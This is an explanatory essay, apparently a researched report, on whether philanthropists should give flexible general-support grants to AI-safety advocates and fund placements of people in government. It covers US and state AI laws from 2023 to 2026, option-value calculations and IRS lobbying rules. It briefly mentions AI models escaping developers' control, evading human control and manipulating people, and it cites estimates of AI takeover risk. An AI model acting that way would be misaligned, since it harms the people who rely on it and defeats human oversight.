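# Flexible funding for AI-safety policy advocacy and early placement of people in government

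## Two strategies and the shifts in US AI policy since 2023

Flexible funding of advocacy and early placement of people in government are two ways philanthropists try to influence policy on artificial intelligence (AI). These donors think advanced AI could do very large-scale harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developers' control, and they want governments to lower that risk. But they can't predict which laws or agencies they will be able to influence in two years, because elections change who runs the agencies, governors veto bills, and new AI capabilities change which rules would be sensible. Neither strategy requires donors to predict these changes correctly.

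A policy lever is a specific action a government can take to change how companies build or use AI, such as a testing requirement or an export control on advanced chips. Funders of advocacy conventionally choose a lever first and then make a restricted grant, which the recipient must spend on a named project, policy or deliverable. Flexible funding, which grantmakers usually call general support, lets the recipient spend the money on whatever it judges most useful. If a bill dies in committee, an advocacy group with general support can move its lawyers to a different bill or a different state without asking the funder for permission.

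Placement means getting a person into a government post with the help of an outside organization. The post may come through a fellowship, a secondment from an employer, a political appointment or an ordinary hire. The donor pays before anyone knows what the important decisions will be, hoping that someone who understands AI will already work in or near the right department when officials make them.

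Discussions of both strategies use a few more terms. A policy window is a short period in which a government is willing to act on a problem. Option value is the value of being able to choose later, when more is known. Sign uncertainty is doubt about whether achieving a goal would do good or harm. For example, a donor might wonder whether a licensing rule would restrain careless developers or mostly protect the biggest ones from competition. A counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant or the person, and anyone who asks whether the money worked has to estimate it.

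### Funders, advocates, programmes and host offices

The largest philanthropic funder of AI-safety work is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Other funders are much smaller. Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, directed a little over $1 million into five grants, according to *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026). The largest, $500,000, went to the research group FAR.AI to develop tests that the European Union's AI Office can use to check whether AI models manipulate people. Another $100,000 paid for polling and press work by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, aimed at maintaining political support for the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute is the government body that tests frontier models, the most capable models of the day.

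Both of those grants are restricted. A third, $301,600 to the Berlin non-profit Future Matters, is harder to classify because it has a defined purpose but is not tied to a particular law or agency. It pays for standing coordination groups across roughly 130 organisations, so that they can respond together when a company releases an alarming new model.

Advocacy groups use such money for research, public education and lobbying. Under US tax law, lobbying roughly means trying to get specific legislation passed, amended or defeated, either by asking legislators directly or by urging the public to press them. A study of how a testing regime could work, or a briefing for congressional staff on what current models can do, generally counts as research or education as long as nobody uses it to call for a vote. The distinction matters because a 501(c)(3) non-profit, which can take tax-deductible gifts,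 may lobby only within limits, while a 501(c)(4) may lobby freely but gifts to it are not deductible. Money for elections often goes through a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates.

Placement involves a fellowship programme and a host office. The programme recruits candidates, usually trains them, and often covers some or all of their pay. The fellow then works in the host office, which may be a legislator's office, a committee or an agency. The host sets the fellow's tasks, so funding a placement does not secure any particular policy.

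### What moved between October 2023 and June 2026

Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, writes in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* that policymakers' interest in AI safety has "waxed and waned dramatically". She gives the example of a series of international summits, the first of which the British government hosted in November 2023 as the "AI Safety Summit". The Paris summit in early 2025 was called the "AI Action Summit", and the US vice president, JD Vance, told the audience there that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Whittlestone attributes the change to some mix of new governments, competing priorities and a growing sense of a race. Interest shifted more often in the United States, and the shifts can be dated from official texts.

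On October 30, 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can cancel it with a signature. The text, which the Federal Register printed as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or meant to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These were large, broadly trained models that performed well at dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, or evading human control. A company had to report:

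- its training activities, current and planned;
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how it protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act, so compliance was compulsory. Until the Commerce Department wrote a more precise definition, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. Advocates now had a new plan, which was to help the department decide where to set those thresholds and what to include in the testing guidelines due within 270 days.

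Two days later, on November 1 (the law firm Akin, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023), the administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, which would carry out part of this work. It would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, and provide environments where researchers could test them (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). Placement programmes now had an obvious office for technical people, though the executive branch had created it without an act of Congress.

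The next big attempt was in California, where many leading AI companies are based. Senate Bill 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and keep the ability to switch off models they directly controlled. The attorney general could have held developers liable if those models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

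Newsom's reasons for the veto left considerable room for another bill. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power, when smaller, specialised ones might be equally dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting. But he also wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted", and that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act. The veto ended the plan to impose liability-backed safety duties through California that year, but his objections gave advocates a fairly precise idea of what a second bill would have to look like. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), three groups behind the first bill, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, announced the same day that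 supporters would keep working on legislation.

Newsom had cited the federal AI Safety Institute as one of the places where experts were doing evidence-based work on these risks. Less than four months later, on January 20, 2025, President Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI executive order, which the institute served. It was the 59th of 78 Biden administration actions that Trump revoked on his first day back in office through the *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). A follow-up order, which the Federal Register (2025) published on January 31, required officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of "global AI dominance". Any plan that depended on the federal reporting duty was now obsolete. The follow-up order also gave the White House 180 days to write an AI action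 plan, which created a smaller opportunity for advocates, who could try to shape the draft.

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and gave CAISI the additional job of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Yet CAISI stayed within NIST and would still test models, through voluntary agreements with developers, for "demonstrable risks" such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation took this to mean that the core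 mission would continue under a new name. That seems right about the testing but too generous about the rest, since CAISI was now also supposed to defend American technology from foreign regulation. A plan to grow the institute into a regulator no longer had a sponsor, but CAISI could still use technical work. For example, it has adopted a common format for recording test results built by the EvalEval Coalition, which received $63,000 from Founders Pledge in 2026.

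On September 29, 2025, a year after his veto, Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, also by Wiener. The bill drew on a report by academics and other experts Newsom had convened. According to the Office of the Governor of California, in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, and companies and the public can report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law also protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties. It took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53.

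Two of the groups that had regretted the loss of the first bill helped to start SB 53. A California Legislature analysis (2025) lists Economic Security California Action, Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and the Secure AI Project as the bill's source. They did not get everything they had asked for. According to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, legislators met opponents' concerns by removing a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and raising the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definitions by regulation. Once SB 53 passed, advocates no longer needed to campaign for a first state law and could campaign to extend this one, helped by a requirement that the state's Department of Technology recommend updates every year. Independent scrutiny later returned in a separate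 bill, SB 813, which sets out a framework for independent assessments of AI systems' safety risks. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney announced that Newsom had signed it.

New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on December 19, 2025 (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). Eight days earlier, Trump had signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order was part of a longer fight over preemption, the overriding of state laws by a federal law on the same subject.

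Legislators had agreed to amend the law she signed in December, and she signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, with effect from January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's text of the amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces the article that the legislature passed in June 2025 with a new one. It defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, the same threshold as in Biden's revoked order and in almost the same words. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone's life is in imminent danger. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation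 and $3 million for each later one.

The amended act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to administer these provisions, funds it with a levy on the large developers, and lets it make rules. Work that advocates had based on the June 2025 text became much less useful, but they could now plan to help write the new office's rules or help staff it.

Then the Trump administration turned to testing. On June 2, 2026, the president signed an order on frontier models and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order classifies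 models by what they can do, though only in the cyber domain, whereas Biden's order used the amount of computation as a proxy for danger until officials could define something better.

Summaries of the order tend to overstate its strength. Founders Pledge, for instance, describes developers granting the government up to 30 days of early access without mentioning that the access is voluntary. The 30 days also end when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before its public release. Under a separate clause, nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Trump had been due to sign a broader version on May 21, twelve days before he signed this one. He postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects", reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology figures (Mitchell 2026,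 *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

The order made it plausible again for advocates to plan on working with this administration on testing models before their wide release, provided that the plan was about cyberattacks and relied on voluntary cooperation. It also changed where such work would happen. The order does not name CAISI, and the Commerce Department, through NIST, has only a consulting role in the new process, so a technical specialist at CAISI might now be one office away from the main decisions. In the same order, Trump gave the government's personnel office 60 days to expand the "hiring and placement pathways" for cybersecurity specialists in the US Tech Force, a federal recruitment programme for technologists.

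## The argument for flexible funding under uncertainty about policy

Most of the shifts since 2023 changed which policies advocates could win. Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, had started with a more basic problem, which was that he did not know which policies to want. In 2020 he explained in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* that it was hard to find "intermediate goals", such as new regulations, that would clearly make transformative AI turn out better. By transformative AI he meant software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

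One of his examples of sign uncertainty was tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, which might make a catastrophe less likely or might give the lead to countries with lower safety standards. Another was faster AI development, which could bring economic growth and calmer politics but would leave less time to test the technology.

He used a made-up grant to show how much it matters. Suppose that $1 million has a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit. The expected value is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, at $25,000 a unit. Now suppose that 20 of those 60 percentage points are really a chance of doing 100 units of harm:

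0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20 units

The grant is still twice as likely to do a lot of good as a lot of harm, but each unit now costs $50,000. If the chance of harm rose to 40%, the expected value would be zero. Open Philanthropy practised what it called hits-based giving, accepting many failures for a few very large successes. That approach can succeed despite many grants that achieve nothing, but far fewer that do harm. Because the funder also wanted a minimum benefit per dollar, Muehlhauser often passed over goals he expected to do some good on balance.

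Instead, he mostly funded research on how AI might develop and which goals would help, advocacy for the few goals he already trusted, such as better methods for making sure advanced systems are safe, and work to build expertise. This last group included scholarships and career advice to bring capable people into the field, and training for officials, such as seminars for congressional staff at the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank. Trained officials and good researchers stay useful when the favoured policy changes.

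In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), Muehlhauser was blunter about why he struggled to spend the money. He described three bottlenecks:

- Very few people shared his longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a moral priority. He guessed at a few thousand worldwide, and far fewer had the skills for AI policy.
- He and his colleagues lacked the "strategic clarity" to tell which goals were worth pursuing. After hundreds of hours of discussion with other veterans of the field, he reported "very little consensus on which intermediate goals are net-positive to pursue". They could not even agree on whether slower AI progress would reduce the risk.
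- He found it hard to hand the problem to outside researchers, because people without a longtermist perspective would tend to approach the questions differently.

These problems made each other worse. With a clear list of goals, he could have funded any competent group pursuing them, whatever its reasons.

He advised individuals to build skills and credibility so that they could be useful later, especially in an "AI crunch time" of consequential decisions. He also cautioned that several people, himself included, had spent years on strategy research without obviously getting much further. Open Philanthropy kept trying, and commissioned the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* from Rethink Priorities. In late 2022, Rethink Priorities asked 229 people how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals, and 107 replied. The length of the list suggests how open the question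 still was.

### What it is worth to choose later

Neither of Muehlhauser's posts argues for unrestricted grants to advocates. That case rests on option value, for which decision theory has a standard expression. Let v be the value of backing a particular policy lever, which depends on how politics turns out. E means the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, and max means the best of the available levers. A donor who has to choose today compares the levers' averages and takes the best one, which gives max E[v]. A recipient who chooses after seeing the outcome takes the best lever each time, which gives E[max v]. So:

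gain from flexibility = E[max v] − max E[v] − cost of switching − cost of misjudgement

The difference between the first two terms can't be negative, because someone who chooses later can always pick the lever the donor would have picked. It is zero if the same lever is best in every outcome. The two costs can make the total negative.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Two levers, A and B, are equally likely to open, and only one of them will. Backing the one that opens is worth 100 and backing the other is worth 0. A grant restricted to either lever is therefore worth 50, while a flexible recipient with perfect judgement and no extra costs would get 100. Suppose more realistically that the recipient loses 10% to the overhead of staying ready for both and picks correctly 80% of the time:

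0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72

In the formula, the option is worth 50, and subtracting 10 for overhead and 18 for mistakes leaves a gain of 22. Flexible funding does better only if the recipient's accuracy is above about 56%, a little better than chance, since 0.9 × 0.56 × 100 is roughly 50. But a donor who is already 80% sure that A will open can expect 80 from a restricted grant, compared with 72 from a flexible grant to a recipient with the same 80% accuracy.

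Flexible funding protects against a real loss. In the summer of 2001, the US Congress was seriously considering a Patients' Bill of Rights, but dropped it after the attacks of September 11. Donors to that campaign were unlucky, but if they had given general support, the groups could at least have moved their unspent money to other work.

If backing the wrong lever does harm valued at 60, the restricted grant is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20. The flexible grant is worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 60) = 61.2, assuming money lost to overhead does neither good nor harm. Both grants are worth less than before, but the gap between them has grown from 22 to 41.2, and the recipient now needs to be right only about 51% of the time for the flexible grant to be the better choice.

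Flexibility helps with sign uncertainty only if somebody finds out the sign in time, so it made sense for Muehlhauser to put research near the top of his list. The 80% figure depends on the recipient recognising the right lever before spending the money. It's usually easy to find out which lever is available. Newsom, for example, published his reasons for vetoing SB 1047. But whether a policy does more good than harm may stay unclear for years after it becomes law. If the recipient is only guessing, the flexible grant in the second example is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, slightly less than the restricted one.

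People sometimes change their minds about which policies help. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, Muehlhauser (2023) wrote that a year earlier he had weakly favoured measures to boost the US industry, such as subsidies for chip factories. He now weakly expected them to do net harm, partly because they would probably bring transformative AI sooner, though more analysis could return him to his earlier view. A donor with the same views who made a three-year grant for chip subsidies in 2022 would have spent most of it on a policy they no longer supported.

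### Whether the good policies are already known

Muehlhauser's 2023 post mainly listed twelve policies he had come to favour. They included licences for developing frontier models, tracking of advanced chips, safety tests with some independent evaluation, incident reporting and clearer liability for developers. "Much has changed", he wrote of the two years since his earlier doubts. But he warned that none of the twelve had received enough scrutiny and that they could turn out to be harmful in many ways.

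Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the now-closed Washington advocacy group Center for AI Policy, argued in 2025 that this tentative support was no longer appropriate. He thinks the sensible proposals mostly amount to requiring a company to check with someone other than its chief executive, such as an insurer, an auditor or a regulator, before it releases a billion-dollar model. He considers this so plainly better than no check that no more research is needed to justify it.

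His cost-benefit calculation is arithmetically right but less convincing than it looks, because it assumes an answer to Muehlhauser's question. He puts the cost of a strict regime at about $1 billion a year for the whole industry and weighs it against a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths, worth $1 trillion even at only $1 million a life. But if a badly designed law raised the chance of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points, the same calculation would give an expected loss of $1 trillion.

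Green-Lowe also has separate reasons for thinking the sign is positive, and they are better than the calculation. Muehlhauser worried in 2020 that regulation would favour laxer countries. Green-Lowe replies that companies which won't move a hundred miles to escape Silicon Valley rents are unlikely to move abroad to escape an audit. He adds that a $1 million audit wouldn't drive out a competitor that can afford $1 billion of computing. Companies could still shift investment abroad, for instance by building their next data centres there. His replies are also much more convincing for light duties such as audits than for licensing, where the government could refuse permission altogether.

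Experts had given him some support. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, in *New Survey* (2023), reported overwhelming support among 51 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society for practices such as pre-release risk assessments and third-party audits. But someone can want a company to commission an audit and still have doubts about a law requiring one.

Green-Lowe also argues against waiting, because legislation is slow to take effect. Even a popular bill needs at least six to nine months in Congress, and then an agency has to hire staff, write rules and give companies time to comply. He estimated that a bill introduced in May 2025 with massive support might change companies' behaviour by October 2027. Since that support did not exist and would take years to build, he thought 2030 was more realistic. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, now reasons similarly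 about its own spending. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, which it published in September 2026, argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years.

This is a good argument against holding money back, but it doesn't apply to flexible grants. The recipient can start hiring lobbyists and getting to know legislators on the first day, and can use those lobbyists and relationships for whichever bill comes up. Green-Lowe himself wanted donors to make generous multi-year commitments to advocacy groups, because experienced political staff with families and mortgages avoid jobs that may end in a year.

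His view does undercut the option-value argument in one respect. If independent checks are the best policy however politics turns out, then E[max v] equals max E[v], and the freedom to choose a different policy is worth nothing. Being able to switch bills still matters, though. California legislators took independent audits out of SB 53 in 2025, and independent assessment came back later in SB 813, so even an advocate who had never doubted the value of audits would have had to switch.

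### Research against advocacy

Segerie (2026), in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, goes further than Green-Lowe. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie runs CeSIA, a French AI-safety think tank, and says this gives him a stake in the matter. He estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. By Green-Lowe's count, US AI governance has about 202 full-time researchers and 56 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. Segerie would like one advocate per researcher, or even three.

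Segerie uses estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, to show what political will could achieve. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if companies and governments carry on much as they do today, and about 7% under a strong international agreement. He has since raised the second figure to about 19%, which means an agreement would cut the risk by 58% rather than 84%. These are one person's guesses, and the size of the revision shows how hard such risks are to estimate, but Segerie's argument requires only that an agreement would lower the risk.

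Some of Segerie's evidence for low awareness is weaker than he first thought. He searched 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance and found the word "takeover" in only one. A reader then used an AI model to search the same submissions for discussion of losing control of AI and similar worries, and found it in 108 of them, or 7%. Segerie accepted that his search had been too narrow, but after checking again he maintained that under 1% framed the danger as a threat to humanity's survival.

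Awareness also may not lead to action. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, covered 111 US national-security practitioners. Of these, 61% thought the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for US leadership in AI. One of them still expected safety to "occupy a back seat" to rapid development. These people have evidently thought about the danger, so they may not need another conversation about it.

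Segerie doesn't expect much from a single conversation. He cites work by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla on long, personal doorstep conversations, one of the most effective methods of persuasion tested. Ten-minute conversations moved attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, a very small shift. A half-hour with a minister's chief of staff, who has twenty other priorities, will probably do no better. So he wants funders to stop treating it as waste when several groups repeat the same message to the same officials.

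The dispute is partly about what research can still achieve. In 2021, Muehlhauser argued for research because it might show which goals were good, though he admitted that it hadn't shown much by then. If that is still true, the case for waiting for more research is weaker, but so is the case for confident lobbying, since an effective campaign for a harmful policy is worse than an ineffective one. Segerie partly concedes this, as he would still fund research that could show his own strategy to be harmful.

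It depends even more on how likely people think a catastrophe is. The policy writer Dean Ball takes superintelligence fairly seriously but worries that early laws will lock in the wrong approach. Segerie replies that if the risk of a takeover is close to 50%, doing nothing would cause far more harm than a clumsy law. The two could agree on every fact about how Congress works and still disagree about early laws, because Ball thinks a catastrophe is much less likely.

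General support looks attractive to a donor who accepts Segerie's diagnosis, because a group that has met the same officials ten times can use those relationships for any bill. Segerie also prefers to explain the risk instead of just handing over a recommendation, because officials who never understood the reason for a rule can't defend it once circumstances change. But he largely accepts a point by the AI researcher Richard Ngo that raising alarm without a concrete proposal can backfire. For example, worried people may start their own AI company. Advocates therefore need a definite demand, which is hard to reconcile with funding designed to let them change their minds.

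### Firm positions and drifting grantees

Some groups are effective because everyone knows what they want. Segerie's example is the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which got hundreds of organisations to make one demand and won a Nobel Peace Prize. He thinks the choice of demand may matter less than everyone making the same one. He says industry lobbyists already have this advantage because they all want less regulation. A legislator who takes a risk on a bill also wants allies who will still be there next year, which makes a group that often moves to better opportunities a poor ally.

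In the illustration, the flexible grant was worth 72 and the restricted one 50. If a reputation for commitment made a group 44% more effective whenever its own lever opened, the restricted grant would also be worth 72 (0.5 × 144), and any larger effect would make it the better choice. Nobody knows whether the true figure is 10% or 100%. The donor can also split the money between two committed groups, one for each lever. At the same 44%, this yields 72 whichever lever opens, though half of the money always goes to the lever that does not open.

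A donor can also choose the problem and leave the policy response open. Muehlhauser's 2020 post opens with an example. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on preventing the spread of its nuclear weapons. Ash Carter, who co-wrote the task force's report, briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar that November, then stayed to help their staff draft a bill. Nunn recalled that they built a consensus in the Senate within three to four weeks. The resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads by 2013. The foundations had to predict the subject but not the bill. Their problem was also easier than the one AI funders face, because hardly anyone thought that securing stray warheads might be a mistake.

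The recipient might also use its freedom for something the donor never wanted. In the illustration, a choice counts as correct only if the donor would also call it correct, so a group with excellent political judgement but somewhat different aims could easily fall below 56%.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026, guards against this. The funder sets a higher bar for unrestricted grants than for project grants, and it expects an applicant's plans to closely match the work the applicant has already done successfully. An organisation whose plans have changed a lot should apply for a project grant instead. The funder also assesses applicants' "strategic judgment", including their ability to decide well under uncertainty and time pressure. These conditions limit drift, but they also make the funding less flexible. A group could probably still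 move from one bill to another but would find it hard to change its mission, so funding would be slow to shift if events called for a completely different kind of work.

### How much of the uncertainty remained in 2026

Donors now know more than Muehlhauser did in 2020, though only about some policies. Incident reporting was one of his twelve tentative ideas, and California and New York have since enacted versions of it. A duty to report dangerous failures seems unlikely to increase the risk of a catastrophe.

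Others have looked for policies that make sense whatever the answers to the open questions. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, do this in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026). They accept that it's unclear how much automated AI research would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be, but still conclude that governments should take some preparatory steps now.

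Outside that set, informed people are still unsure whether policies would do more good than harm. Nick Marsh wrote *Early US policy priorities for AGI* (2025) as a guest author for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that takes the danger very seriously, and he was entirely comfortable with only a few proposals. One was a joint committee of Congress on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. Another was a registry of advanced chips, along with equipment that could restrict a data centre to running existing models, so that the United States and China could check each other's compliance with a future agreement.

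He reported "significant sign-uncertainty" about policies that strengthen the United States against China. Export controls on chips deny China computing power, but they also encourage smuggling and push China to build its own chip industry, which would make an agreement harder to verify later. Data centres secure enough to keep out foreign spies would prevent the theft of models, but they could also hide a sudden leap in capability from the rest of the world. Muehlhauser asked similar questions in 2020 about who should lead and how fast AI should advance, and nobody has settled them.

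Muehlhauser's employer, Coefficient Giving, is nevertheless spending much faster than before. It committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In July 2026 it also announced that Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, was taking over US AI policy from Muehlhauser, who still runs its AI governance and international policy team. In Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), Watney said that philanthropy should help build institutions that keep "well-vetted ideas on the shelf" and bring in people who can debate the tradeoffs, so he evidently expects to make many of the choices later.

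A donor who wants reporting duties or independent tests can therefore be fairly confident that these policies would help, but doesn't know which legislature or agency will act next. A flexible grant suits that kind of uncertainty. Flexibility is less useful to a donor interested in export controls or a government-run AI project, because a group that can't tell which of these would help gains little from being free to switch between them.

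## How flexible advocacy grants are structured and judged

A donor who chooses flexible funding still has to decide what kind of organisation to fund and on what terms. In the United States, tax law determines much of this. It also gives general support an advantage that the option-value calculation leaves out. A foundation's flexible grant can legally end up paying for lobbying, as long as the foundation and the group did not agree on the lobbying beforehand.

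### What US tax law allows

A 501(c)(3) charity may lobby as long as lobbying is an insubstantial part of its work, a standard with no number attached. A charity that would rather have a number can file a form with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, and accept a spending cap instead. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the formula. The charity may spend on lobbying 20% of the first $500,000 of its annual spending on its charitable purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a maximum of $1 million. The statute, in govinfo's *Internal Revenue Code § 4911*, also limits grassroots lobbying, which means trying to influence legislation through public opinion, to a quarter of the total. For charities of different sizes, this works out as follows:

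| Charity's annual spending | Lobbying cap | Cap as a share of spending | Grassroots limit within the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | 20% | $25,000 |
| $2 million | $250,000 | 12.5% | $62,500 |
| $5 million | $400,000 | 8% | $100,000 |
| $17 million | $1 million | 5.9% | $250,000 |
| $50 million | $1 million | 2% | $250,000 |

A charity that exceeds its lobbying cap pays a 25% tax on the excess, and one that lobbies excessively over four years may lose its tax exemption. Splitting a big group into several small charities doesn't avoid the limit if one of them controls the others' decisions on legislation, because the statute then treats them as one organisation.

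The cap covers less than many donors assume. Besides research, the statute exempts technical advice that a legislative committee has asked for in writing. More importantly for AI policy, a 2004 IRS information letter confirms that the limits have "no effect on contact with executive branch officials" about regulations. So a charity could spend its whole budget on detailed comments for New York's new AI office, or on helping CAISI design tests, and none of it would count toward the cap. Asking a governor's aide to help amend a bill would count.

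The IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations* describes an absolute ban on charities supporting or opposing candidates in elections, directly or indirectly. Charities may still hold public forums or register voters if they don't favour any candidate.

Many large donors give through a private foundation, a type of charity that usually gets its money from one family or company. Private foundations face stricter lobbying rules than public charities. According to the IRS, a foundation that spends money on lobbying owes a tax of 20% of the amount, and another 100% if it doesn't correct the mistake in time. Managers who knowingly agreed to the spending can also owe tax.

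The same foundation can still support a charity that lobbies. In an example from the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, a charity tells a foundation that it tries to influence state mental-health laws. The foundation gives it general support anyway and owes no tax, even though the charity later uses the grant for that lobbying. This is allowed because the foundation didn't earmark the money, which the 2004 letter defines as agreeing, orally or in writing, that the charity will use the grant for lobbying. A foundation may therefore know that a group lobbies, and presumably may hope that it will, as long as the two haven't agreed on it. The grant contract doesn't have to forbid lobbying. The IRS accepts a contract that states there is no such agreement, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

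Under the IRS's *Specific project grants*, a foundation may fund a project that includes some lobbying if its grant is no larger than the project's non-lobbying budget for that year. Suppose a campaign for AI audits costs $500,000, including $100,000 for lobbying. One foundation can give up to $400,000. A foundation doesn't have to consider other funders' grants, so two foundations could give $250,000 each and cover the whole campaign. If the charity then spends more on lobbying than it had budgeted, the foundation owes no tax the first time. If the foundation pays a second instalment and the charity overspends on lobbying again, the foundation owes tax.

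Many funders forbid lobbying with project grants, which makes the grantee's work harder, according to *Project Grant Rule* (2023) by Alliance for Justice, a group that advises non-profits on advocacy law. A restricted grant for AI policy may therefore come with a lobbying ban that the law doesn't require.

The IRS lets a 501(c)(4) organisation lobby without limit and do some election work, as long as the election work isn't its main activity. But under the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)*, a foundation that gives to a 501(c)(4) has to look into the group first, collect annual reports and obtain a signed promise that none of the money will go to lobbying or to influencing an election. Money for lobbying, which these groups need most, therefore has to come from other sources, mainly individuals.

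Individuals pay more for it. Take someone with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity. Under the federal rules in force since 2026, the first 0.5% of income given away earns no deduction, and the rest saves at most 35%:

$1,000,000 − 0.35 × ($1,000,000 − $25,000) = $658,750

The same gift to a 501(c)(4) costs the donor the full $1 million. Leaving aside state taxes and gifts of shares, the donor should prefer the lobbying group only if a dollar given to it does at least about 1.5 times as much good as a dollar given to the charity. That threshold isn't high if lobbying is as neglected as Green-Lowe and Segerie believe, but it helps explain the neglect.

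### The kinds of grant on offer

General support from a large foundation is the standard flexible grant. When Coefficient Giving first funds an AI governance group, it typically prefers to give $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, then decides whether to renew, possibly with more money. That is a short commitment for work that may not change what companies do until 2030. A group can only plan further ahead if it trusts the funder to renew, and newcomers have little evidence to go on because Coefficient Giving rarely gives feedback on first-stage applications.

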